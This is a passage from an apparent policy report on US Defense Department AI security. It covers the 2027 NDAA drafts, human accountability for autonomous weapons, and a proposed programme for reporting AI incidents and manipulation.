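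It is hard to tell how far the Pentagon has got. Neither the June policy nor a report on AI security that it owed Congress by 31 August appears to be public, and the law doesn't require it to publish either. The Pentagon may have missed the deadlines or met them privately. There is some reason for optimism, since Lawfare identifies AI security as a subject on which Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, and Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes AI "employed securely". The act provides no money, but Congress asked the Pentagon to identify the resources it needs, so a budget line could still follow.

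The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act is in doubt. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the Iran war. House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification bill to the House version (Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

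Both chambers' drafts would tighten the rules on autonomous weapons. The House draft would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force, which would at least make clear whose job it is to act as the human backup. An early text from the House Armed Services Committee also contains a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

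If that programme becomes law, it could help estimate the missing probability. Units would report suspected manipulation, and after a year or two the Pentagon would have a count, though it would be too low because operators can report only the attacks they notice.
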